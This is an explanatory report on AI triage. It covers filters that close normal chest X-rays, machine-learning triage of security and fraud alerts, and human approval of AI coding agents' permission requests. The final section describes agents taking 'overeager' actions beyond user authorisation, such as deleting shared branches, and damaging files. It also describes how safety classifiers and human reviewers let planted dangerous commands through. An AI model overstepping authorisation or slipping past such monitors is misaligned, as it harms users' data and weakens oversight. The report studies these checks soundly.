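The software in that evaluation was ChestLink, which writes a report by itself when it classifies an X-ray as normal with high confidence. Its maker, Oxipit, says it may automate 15% to 40% of daily reporting. The top of that range looks optimistic for a hospital like those in the British evaluation, since reaching it would require ChestLink to recognise nearly 90% of the normal X-rays with high confidence. Radiology Today reports that in a Danish study of 1,529 patients, the rate for normal X-rays among outpatients was only 11.6%.

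The same study compared ChestLink with radiologists' reports, and Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* puts the AI's sensitivity for abnormal X-rays at 99.1%. The gap doesn't show that the AI reads X-rays better than radiologists do. A filter that clears only the most obviously normal images is bound to have a high sensitivity, because it flags everything else. Radiologists have to decide about every image, and their reports may leave out findings they consider unimportant.

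The study's lead author, Louis Plesner, told Health Imaging that his team found no X-ray on which the AI had made a major mistake. The study included only 1,100 abnormal X-rays, too few to rule out rare serious errors.

A much larger British test did find some misses. In *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran a different product, Annalise CXR, for a year at five NHS hospital sites. It was a silent trial, meaning that nobody acted on the AI's results. The AI called 12,422 of 63,083 X-rays normal (20%). Radiologists' reports seemed to disagree on about 750 of those, but 412 of the disagreements came from errors by the software that classified the reports. Experts reviewed the rest and confirmed 31 clinically significant misses.

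In Storey and colleagues' study, the filter missed a finding on 31 of the 12,422 X-rays it closed, or one in 400. The paper gives the miss rate as 0.05% because it divides by all 63,083 X-rays, including those the filter did not close and so could not miss a finding on. For comparison, PRAIM's radiologists found one cancer in every 5,800 mammograms tagged normal.

Radiologists miss things too. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* used AI to look for findings missing from 25,104 X-ray reports at two hospitals. Radiologists confirmed 35 relevant misses, or one in about 720, mostly lung nodules. This rate can't be compared directly with the filter's, which was almost twice as high. The 35 misses include only those that AI noticed, the filter's 31 include only those that radiologists noticed, and the radiologists' reports covered difficult X-rays as well as easy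 ones.

The 31 findings matter more than the comparison for a hospital deciding whether to close these X-rays, because its radiologists had reported them and the filter would have lost them. The hospital would also avoid some false alarms by radiologists, which the trial's abstract doesn't count.

These studies can't show whether a filter would change how radiologists read, because the radiologists still read every X-ray. Filtering would raise the share of abnormal X-rays only modestly, from about 47% to 57% in the silent trial (calculated from the reported accuracy). Losing the quick, easy cases might affect radiologists more than that increase would.

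The newest proposals would have AI interpret every X-ray, not just close normal cases. In a 2026 debate on autonomous chest X-ray reading, reported by RSNA, a speaker named Hong described a comparison of four generative AI systems. Between 28% and 67% of their output was acceptable, and between 5% and 55% contained invented findings (hallucinations). A hospital can't assume that evidence for a cautious normal-or-abnormal filter applies to these broader systems.

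### What carries over from one filter to another

The table compares the filters. The cervical figures are based on the assumption that FocalPoint's slides had the trial's average rate of disease, and the eye figures are for one photograph per eye.

| Workflow | Closed unread | Finding counted as a miss | Cases closed per miss | Next routine check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cervical slides, MAVARIC | 22% | CIN2 or worse | about 480 | 3 or 5 years later at the time |
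| Diabetic eyes, South London | 38% | Referable eye disease | about 350 | 1 or 2 years later |
| Chest X-rays, silent trial | 20% | Clinically significant finding | about 400 | None |

The filters close surprisingly similar numbers of cases per miss, but they aren't equally safe. Precancerous changes in the cervix usually take years to become cancer, so a later screen can often find them in time. A patient with a collapsed lung may need treatment the same day, and if the software wrongly reports an X-ray as normal, the patient has no later screening appointment where someone might notice.

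A filter that works well in one setting can be unacceptable in another solely because prevalence differs. For example, a filter could close half of all cases at 99% sensitivity, losing 1% of the positives, in two different settings. In breast screening, with 6 cancers per 1,000 women, it would close about 8,300 exams for each cancer it lost. In a queue where 47% of cases are positive, like the chest X-rays in the silent trial, it would close only about 106 cases for each positive it lost.

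The next visit is also a weaker safeguard if the same software reads the new image. Disease that has grown should be easier to detect, but a feature that caused the software to miss it once may do so again. A programme can measure this by checking how the software previously scored the patients whose disease it finds in random checks.

Even within one programme, a safe removal rate can become unsafe without any change to the software. Scotland used to screen people with diabetes every year, but since 2022 those with two clear results in a row can wait two years. A person whose disease the filter misses at two screenings in a row now waits two years for the next one instead of one.

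## Does machine-learning triage relieve alert fatigue in fraud and security teams?

Machine-learning triage can cut the number of alerts a security team receives, but there is little evidence that it makes analysts less tired or more accurate. Alert fatigue is a decline in attention among people who receive many false alerts. In the closest experiment, people with far fewer false alerts worked faster, but they reported the same workload and got about the same share of decisions right. In tests on recorded attacks, AI triage can also close a large share of the alerts about real attacks. There is even less evidence on fraud teams, and a public benchmark for dividing their work relies on simulated analysts.

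### How an alert becomes a decision

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers for attacks. Its detection software raises an alert when network traffic or system logs match a rule or score as unusual. A central system collects the alerts, combines related ones and ranks them. A junior analyst opens an alert, searches the logs for context, and closes it or escalates it to a senior colleague. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that a closed alert may get no further review.

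Fraud teams work much the same way. A rule or model scores each payment or account application, software approves the low scores and may block the highest, and analysts decide the rest, sometimes while the customer waits. Money-laundering investigators usually look at transfers that have already happened, and an escalated case can end in a report to the authorities.

Fraud and security teams receive an alert only when a rule or model has found something suspicious, whereas a mammogram joins the reading list because a woman is due for screening. AI triage of alerts is therefore a second filter, and neither it nor the analyst can catch an attack that raised no alert.

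### Why most alerts are false

Attacks are so rare that even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alerts. In 2000, Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through the arithmetic for a small network with two intrusions among 100,000 events a day. The share of alerts that are real is

p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × a)

Here p is the share of events that are intrusions, s is the detector's sensitivity, and a is the share of harmless events that set off an alert. The table applies the formula to Axelsson's network.

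| Harmless events that set off an alert | False alerts per day | Alerts that are real, if the detector catches every intrusion | Alerts that are real, if it catches 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% | 58% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 1.4% |

In the bottom row, the detector correctly classifies 99.9% of harmless events, yet at least 98% of its alerts are false. Its sensitivity has little effect on that share compared with its false-alarm rate. Axelsson expected a security officer to start ignoring alerts even if only half were false. He relied on studies of power stations, mills and ships because nobody had run such experiments on security staff.

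Triage can raise the share of real cases far more in this queue than in a mammography list. If a model closes 90 of the 100 false alerts and keeps both real ones, the share of real alerts rises from one in 51 to one in six. That is 8.5 times as high, compared with 2.3 times in PRAIM.

### What analysts call a false positive

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven security operations centres (SOCs), five of them British. Of those surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often produce false positives and two disagreed. The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate. Asked what such figures meant, practitioners explained that most of these alerts were "benign triggers", where the rule worked as intended but the activity had a legitimate explanation. One SOC customer sold a product called a "drop table",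 which is also a database command for deleting data. Every sale set off an attack alert, and the SOC couldn't switch the rule off because real attackers use the same words.

Later work has treated the estimate as a measurement. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on an AI triage system, cites Alahmadi's group for false-positive rates approaching 99%, alongside industry reports of 40–45%.

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 14.4 million network alerts at an American supercomputing centre between December 2020 and July 2022. Benign triggers caused 49% of the alerts and failed attacks caused 27%. Successful attacks caused 1,114 alerts, or about 0.01%, and the researchers couldn't explain the remaining 24%. The centre opens part of its network to outside researchers, so a company with a strict firewall might see a different mix.

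The share of alerts in this queue that are positive therefore depends on the definition. It is more than a quarter if failed attacks count, but about one in 13,000 if only successful ones do. The definition may also explain why SOC staff interviewed for *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) didn't see false positives as a serious problem. An analyst who regards a benign trigger as a correct alert wouldn't count it as a false positive, however much time it took.

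Contracts affect analysts' decisions too. Staff at SOCs that monitor other companies' networks for a fee told Alahmadi's group that analysts escalate many doubtful alerts for fear of failing to warn a customer. Their threshold for escalating may depend more on the risk of a fine or complaint than on the share of real attacks in the queue.

Analysts can also be right without knowing why. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026), 12 analysts at a European SOC reviewed six real cases from their own workplace. They made the correct decision 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. Neither expertise nor confidence predicted good explanations.

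Developers commonly train alert filters on analysts' past decisions, according to the survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026). A filter trained on an analyst's error will tend to repeat it, and once the filter closes such alerts itself, no analyst will see them and correct the error. Moosmann and colleagues chose cases of varied difficulty, so analysts' error rate in everyday work may be lower than one in six.

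### Reported fatigue and measured performance

Security companies publish much larger surveys, but these measure opinions. According to Security Magazine's *90% of SOC analysts believe current threat detection tools are effective* (2023), the vendor Vectra AI surveyed 2,000 analysts and put the cost of manual triage at $3.3 billion a year in the United States. In the 2022 Cloud Security Alert Fatigue Report, another industry survey covered by the magazine, 62% of respondents said alert fatigue had contributed to staff turnover. These answers can't show whether tired analysts missed attacks or whether fewer alerts would have reduced turnover.

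It is hard to attribute a single failure to alert fatigue, as the 2013 theft of card data from the retailer Target shows. Alahmadi and colleagues report that Target's software detected the malware and its Bangalore team escalated the alert, but its Minneapolis team took no action. They suggest that staff may have distrusted the new tool. Whatever the reason, the alert had already passed the first stage of triage, so a better filter at that stage wouldn't have helped.

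A randomised experiment comes closer to testing the effect of a queue with fewer false alarms. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), 51 volunteers, recruited at a North Carolina university from security courses, computing email lists and the security office, judged 50 alerts about "impossible travel", where someone logs in from two cities too far apart to travel between in the time between logins. Some alerts had an innocent explanation, such as software that disguises a user's location. Participants didn't know how many alerts were real and got no feedback.

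| | 50% of alerts false | 86% of alerts false |
|---|---|---|
| Real and false alerts | 25 and 25 | 7 and 43 |
| Real alerts escalated (mean) | 78% | 69% |
| Escalated alerts that were real (median) | 80% | 33% |
| All decisions correct (mean) | 75% | 76% |
| Time for the task (median) | 13.4 min | 18.8 min |

The difference in real alerts escalated could be due to chance, and the medians differed slightly in the opposite direction (83% and 86%). The mix of alerts explains the difference in the third row, which the researchers present as a large improvement. The averages imply that people with the cleaner queue wrongly escalated about 28% of their false alerts, versus about 23% in the noisier queue. If they had judged the noisier queue with the same accuracy, only about 31% of their escalations would have been real.

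People whose queue had fewer false alerts worked faster, taking 15.6 seconds per alert instead of 21.4. But the experiment drew its false alerts at random, while a triage model would close the easiest ones and leave the puzzling ones. The time saved per alert might therefore disappear in a real triaged queue. In mammography, removing normal exams increases the average reading time because those exams are quick to read.

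The two groups also gave similar ratings for mental demand, effort and frustration. This is weak evidence that triage doesn't relieve fatigue, since the task took less than an hour and fatigue may build up over months. Triage might also improve detection only when real attacks are much rarer than in this experiment. The paper cites a phishing study by Sawyer and Hancock in which people missed more malicious emails when 99% of the messages were harmless.

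### Alerts removed and attacks lost

Simple automation can remove many alerts without making the queue manageable. The supercomputing centre introduced a system that automatically blocks the source of some alerts, mainly when they match high-confidence attack patterns. It handled 44.9% of alerts in the period that Yang and colleagues analysed. That still left 13,764 network alerts a day for a team of nine. At 15.6 seconds each, reading them all would take about 60 hours of work each day.

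Language models could in principle do more, because they can search logs for context as an analyst does. Tsegai and colleagues built ALERT-BENCH, a test that replays four days of recorded logs containing a multi-stage attack. An AI agent could search the surrounding logs before closing or escalating each of 1,247 alerts, 225 of which were related to the attack. The researchers compared five established ways of organising an agent's reasoning, all using GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, and then designed a sixth system, AIDA. The table shows AIDA and three of the others, with figures marked "about" calculated from the reported scores.

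| Method | Attack alerts closed by mistake | Alerts escalated |
|---|---|---|
| One short investigation | 40.4% | about 11% |
| Majority vote of three investigations | 54.2% | 8.5% |
| Agent questions and revises its own answer | 70.2% | about 11% |
| AIDA | 3.1% | 18.4% |

A perfect system would have escalated 18.0% of the alerts, so the queues in the first three rows were lighter because those methods missed attacks. The agents often treated a search that found nothing as evidence of safety. One method closed 99% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, but only 30% when at least one search returned something. Reviewing its own work made the method in the third row less accurate, because it corrected 25 wrong decisions but reversed 132 correct ones.

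The five methods often missed different attacks. Escalating every alert that at least one of them flagged would have caught 199 of the 225 attack alerts, along with 143 false ones (calculated from the reported overlap).

AIDA divides the work among three agents. One gathers evidence and commits to an answer, a second challenges that answer without access to the first agent's private reasoning, and a third decides or asks for more evidence. AIDA also requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate one. The results are impressive, but the researchers designed AIDA after studying failures on these same alerts, so it may do less well on another network. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from scanning a website for weaknesses and only two came from an attacker gaining higher privileges, which is far more serious.

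AIDA's result also looks better because real alerts were common in the test, making up 18% of the total. About 95% of the alerts it escalated were real, and it wrongly escalated only about 1.2% of the harmless ones. If just 0.01% of alerts were real, as with successful attacks at the supercomputing centre, the same error rates would mean that fewer than one in 100 escalated alerts was real.

Results in other evaluations range from near-perfect to worse than random selection. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 classified 98 of 100 alerts correctly when half were real. It also caught four of the five real attacks in a set of 35 alerts, but five attacks are too few to estimate a miss rate. *CT0* (2026) tested a model on 1.59 million recorded alerts, grouped into 47,064 records by computer, type of alert and five-minute period. When the model had to choose about a quarter of the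 records for review, it kept 6.0% of those linked to attacks. A random choice would have kept about 25%, and a simple rule that gave priority to the records with the most alerts kept 42.4%. The model saw only the type of alert and a rough count, whereas the agents in ALERT-BENCH could search for context.

None of these evaluations had analysts judge the alerts left in the queue. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) represents the analyst only as a number in a mathematical model. As the share of the alerts reviewed by the analyst rises, the false-alarm rate falls from 12.6% to 0.7%, but detection also falls from 97.1% to 88.5%, because the modeled analyst wrongly dismisses one real attack in ten. That miss rate stays the same however many alerts the analyst reads, so the model can't show whether triage relieves fatigue.

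### Fraud alerts and limited analyst time

A fraud team that uses AI to defer cases to analysts has to decide which cases need an analyst and which analyst gets each one. Analysts recognise different kinds of fraud, and each can handle a limited number of alerts a day. Suppose Ana and Ben each have time for one more account application. The table gives the chance that each analyst would misjudge an application.

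| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Application 1 | 5% | 10% |
| Application 2 | 10% | 40% |

Ana is better than Ben at both applications, and she is best at application 1. But the expected number of errors is 0.45 if she takes application 1 and Ben takes application 2, and 0.20 if they swap. Ana prevents the most errors where her advantage over Ben is largest, which is 30 percentage points on application 2 and only 5 on application 1.

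When there are many alerts, the system looks for the assignment with the lowest total expected cost, given that each alert must go to one analyst or stay with the AI and no analyst can exceed their capacity. Missing a large fraud can be weighted more heavily than delaying an honest customer. Estimating each analyst's error on each kind of case, which the calculation requires, takes many past decisions with known outcomes. Fraud teams often lack those outcomes because disputes arrive late or not at all.

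*FiFAR* (Alves, 2023) provides a public dataset for testing methods that defer cases to human analysts, because none existed. It combines synthetic bank-account fraud data with predictions from 50 simulated analysts with different biases, who rely on different features of a case. It also includes limits on the analysts' workload and 300 test scenarios. Researchers can use it to compare deferral methods that account for analysts' capacity with simpler ones that consider only the AI's confidence.

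Because the analysts are simulated, researchers know exactly how they behave, which makes it easier to compare assignment methods. But the simulation can't show whether real investigators would tire, copy the model's score or change their criterion as the mix of cases changed. A bank would have to test for those effects among its own staff.

### Attackers, bursts and linked alerts

Unlike a tumour, an attacker can deliberately change its behaviour to get past a filter. Axelsson warned that an intruder might gradually teach a detector that learns normal behaviour to accept malicious activity. He also cited advice from 1948 that a burglar should tackle an electronic alarm during normal operation, because staff used to false alarms are likely to be lax. A triage model gives attackers another target. If it closes alerts whenever a search finds nothing, as several agents in ALERT-BENCH tended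 to do, an attacker benefits from leaving few traces or deleting them.

Workload is also less predictable than in screening, where the programme decides how many women to invite. The supercomputing centre averaged about 135,000 alerts a day between 2018 and 2020, and about 25,000 a day in the later period. A new version of the Mirai malware caused a surge in 2018, and scans for a flaw in the widely used Log4j software contributed to peaks in 2022. If a team reviews only as many alerts as it has time for, a real attack needs a higher score to be reviewed during a surge. An attacker could create a surge deliberately. Timing can be a problem even without a surge. More attacks at the centre began outside working hours than during them, but analysts discovered most attacks during working hours.

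Closing alerts one at a time can hide a pattern. In November 2021, an attacker broke into one of the centre's servers through a database account with no password. The break-in raised no alert, but during the previous month the same address had scanned the centre's computers on five separate days, raising one alert each time. An analyst could reasonably have closed each alert as routine scanning. Together they were more unusual, since about three-quarters of attacking addresses were active on only one day.

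Once inside, the attacker used the server to scan and attack other computers, which set off 1,101 alerts before an analyst cut off access about three and a half hours later. This attack appears to account for all but 13 of the 1,114 alerts linked to successful attacks between December 2020 and July 2022. A miss rate calculated per alert can therefore be badly misleading. According to the 2026 survey of AI screening, working systems typically aim to suppress fewer than 2% of malicious alerts. Two per cent of 1,114 is 22, so a filter could meet that target and still close all 13 alerts from the other attacks. A filter that closed 99% of the alerts from the database attack would far exceed the 2% limit, but would still leave 11 for an analyst to notice.

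Counting attacks, or stages of an attack, is more useful than counting records. In *CT0*, an untuned model kept only 5.7% of attack-related records, but these included at least one record from 21 of 48 attack stages. Similarly, an analyst who audits a random sample of closed alerts should see the other alerts from the same computer or account, because each may look harmless alone.

Combining related alerts before review helps, but it can discard evidence. The centre's monitoring tool summarised each scan in one alert and dropped the list of computers scanned. Yang and colleagues recovered the lists from connection records, raising the number of known targets from about 18,000 to 69,000, but the centre keeps those records for only two years.

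Some researchers would rather fix the detection rules than filter the alerts. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) repeats a criticism of machine-learning triage as an "end of pipe" solution, which processes many poor alerts instead of preventing them. More specific rules would leave fewer poor alerts for both analysts and AI systems to process. But teams often reduce false alerts by adding exceptions to a rule, and *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) finds that these exceptions accumulate and persist. An attacker whose activity matches an exception triggers no alert, whereas if a triage model closes an alert by mistake, the team can search its closed alerts for similar ones if it has kept them.

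## What happens when people approve actions escalated by AI agents?

People approve almost every action a coding agent asks to take. In a large test that included planted dangerous actions, they approved most of those too. Developers have responded with filters that automatically approve routine actions, but there is very little evidence on whether people judge the remaining actions better. In the closest experiment, a small simulation, people with a filter stopped slightly fewer unwanted actions than people without one.

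### Why developers added a filter

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software and can act on the user's computer, for example by editing files, running commands or fetching web pages. Some of these actions can do lasting harm, such as deleting data or sending it to a stranger. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, originally asked for approval by default before every file change and command.

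Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, which avoids the requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request included too little information for users to judge the action.

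A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because if nearly all requests are harmless, approving nearly all of them is correct. PRAIM's radiologists, for example, cleared about 96% of women. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of individual requests. That suggests they read plans more closely, but a plan can also be wrong in many ways unrelated to danger.

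Anthropic's filter, auto mode, became the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026. Fixed rules allow actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead. A second model, the classifier, judges everything else. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, because they might lead it to allow something dangerous.

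When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If the classifier's false alarms were independent, three in a row would be extremely unlikely at the rate Anthropic reports. So when the user has to take over, probably either the agent keeps overstepping or the classifier keeps misclassifying a legitimate task, and the user has to work out which.

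Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works similarly. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a sandbox, a restricted area in which the agent can act freely, and a second AI agent that can approve low-risk requests to go beyond it. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that this reviewer approved 99.1% of such requests in internal use, and that 99.93% of all actions went ahead. These figures imply that about 8% of actions needed review.

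### A test with planted dangers

To find out what users miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. In each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The table compares the testers' decisions with the classifier's on the same commands. Two cells are calculated from the published totals.

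| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the classifier caught 89%. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, or about 5%. If they had reviewed everything the classifier allowed, and judged it as they did in the test, the combined catch rate would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

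Reluctance to reject requests is probably only part of the problem. If the testers rejected harmless requests at the 3% rate seen among Claude Code's users, their criterion (reluctance to reject a request or flag a case) was about 1.5, compared with 0.93 for the radiologists in the original Swedish screening. On the same assumption, their d′ (ability to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones) was about 0.8. This calculation is rough because it combines two groups, but it suggests that many testers barely read the requests.

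Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. English mammography readers showed no comparable decline in long sessions. Anthropic's post doesn't report whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point, so the testers who saw it after 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about damage than a developer would.

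Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval as containing serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so if the pipeline flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, that would lower auto mode's percentage even if auto mode didn't prevent any harm.

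### The classifier's error rates

The classifier first runs a quick check that leans towards blocking, then a slower one that rechecks whatever the first flagged. These figures come from Anthropic and describe its own product.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions allowed | Synthetic data leaks allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

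"Overeager" actions go beyond what the user authorised, such as deleting shared branches of a project after a vague request to tidy up. The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Anthropic collected these actions from sessions in which an employee had refused them or someone had flagged them later. The sample therefore omits dangerous actions that nobody noticed, the same verification bias that affects screening studies.

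Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. In its August post, the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The second check would also make dangerous actions much more common in a human reviewer's queue. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 actions are dangerous, and people review whatever the filter flags. After the first check alone, they would see about 93 dangerous actions among nearly 8,600, or 1.1%. After both checks, they would see 83 among about 480, or 17%. That is roughly 170 times the original rate, a far larger increase than PRAIM's filter would cause. The experiments on prevalence suggest that such a large increase would make reviewers more willing to reject requests, but only if they noticed it.

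### What changes with experience

In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for new users.

Anthropic interprets this as experienced users switching from approving each step to watching for trouble. That is plausible, but interruptions are a poor measure of safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). An interruption can also come too late to prevent an irreversible action.

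Across Anthropic's developer platform, 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones, according to Claude's own classifications. This is the opposite of what triage is supposed to do, which is to concentrate human attention on the difficult cases.

Survey evidence also suggests that developers who review code carefully don't necessarily take the same care when approving agents' actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those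 who didn't (70% versus 43%), even after adjusting for how much they used agents.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Among the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Most said they looked harder at requests to write or delete files or gain extra privileges. But people who say they read carefully may still miss dangerous commands, and neither the interviews nor the survey measured that.

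In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied records of actual decisions by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes submitted by AI agents. These decisions were about finished code rather than permission requests. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half, and comments on the code fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of reviews. Approvals of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period. Yu and colleagues think reflexive approval is the best explanation, but they did not measure code quality, and better code would also get more approvals and need fewer comments.

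### The same actions with and without a filter

No published study appears to have measured how accurately users doing real work judge just the escalated actions, before and after a filter is introduced. The closest is a simulation in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an AI assistant through an imaginary day of emails, travel and purchases. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, for example by reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

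Participants were randomly assigned to groups. One group approved or denied every action. In another, a model had already approved 8 necessary actions, so each participant reviewed only the remaining 10, which included all 7 that overreached. Some figures in the table are calculated from the published ones.

| | No filter | Model filter |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 |
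| Requests that were overreach | 39% | 70% |
| Overreach requests approved | 40.3% (96 of 238) | 46.1% (142 of 308) |
| Total decision time (mean) | 142 s | 120 s |
| Time per request | 7.9 s | 12.0 s |

The filter removed 44% of the requests but saved only 16% of the time, probably because the requests it removed were quick to review, as normal mammograms are. People with the filter spent longer on each request, yet approved slightly more of the overreach. The prevalence effect predicts that they would approve less of it, since overreach made up a much larger share of their queue.

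The gap in approvals is small enough to be due to chance, and Yan's statistical tests don't compare these two groups directly. The comparison also covers only the overreach actions, so it doesn't show whether the filter changed how often people refused necessary ones. Overreach was common even without the filter, so the result is weak evidence about queues in which dangerous actions are rare.

Yan designed the study mainly to test a third arrangement, in which participants set standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. Participants chose "ask me" for 81% of the rules and then approved 67% of the overreach requests that reached them. That rate is high partly because people who chose "never" for a kind of action received no requests about it. But this selection effect can't explain why 60% of all overreach actions went ahead under this arrangement,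 compared with 40% when people reviewed each action individually.

Researchers could test the effect of filtering more directly by repeating Anthropic's experiment with two groups, one receiving every request and the other only those a filter escalates. Planting the same dangerous and harmless commands in both queues would show whether filtering changes people's accuracy or only their workload.

### How far the comparison with screening holds

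Harmful actions seem to be rare, as cancers are in screening. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of agents' actions on its developer platform are irreversible, and users presumably wanted most of those. Users are also in a hurry. One developer complained in an interview with Salerno and colleagues that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

Each request also reflects an AI's judgement, because the agent has already chosen the action. If a filter then escalates it, the user knows that a second AI judged it potentially risky. Automation bias could push her towards approval or refusal, depending on which AI she trusts more. She may also assume an action is safe if she isn't asked to approve it, as some clinicians seem to have assumed safety when an AI withheld its prediction.

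But a permission request often contains much less of the evidence than a mammogram. A short command can run a long script that the request doesn't show, and whether a deletion is acceptable can depend on something the user said an hour earlier. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Permission requests may therefore need more reading time than mammograms, yet Yan's participants spent only about 8 to 12 seconds on each request.

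Many actions also have no equivalent of a biopsy, an independent test that could show whether approving them was right. Yan counted a call to the airport to confirm a flight as overreach because the task didn't include it, but more than 80% of participants in both groups approved it. They may have overlooked the problem or wanted the call made. OpenAI measured how often its automated reviewer accepted requests that users had approved. A high rate shows that the reviewer won't annoy those users, but if they had clicked without reading, it doesn't show that the actions were safe.

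Developers also have a personal motive to approve actions, because they want the agent to finish their task, whereas a radiologist has no personal stake in clearing a particular woman. Refusing a request delays the developer immediately, while the harm from approving it is uncertain and may fall on someone else. Developers don't reliably review more closely when the stakes are higher. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers of safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did for six of seven types of action.
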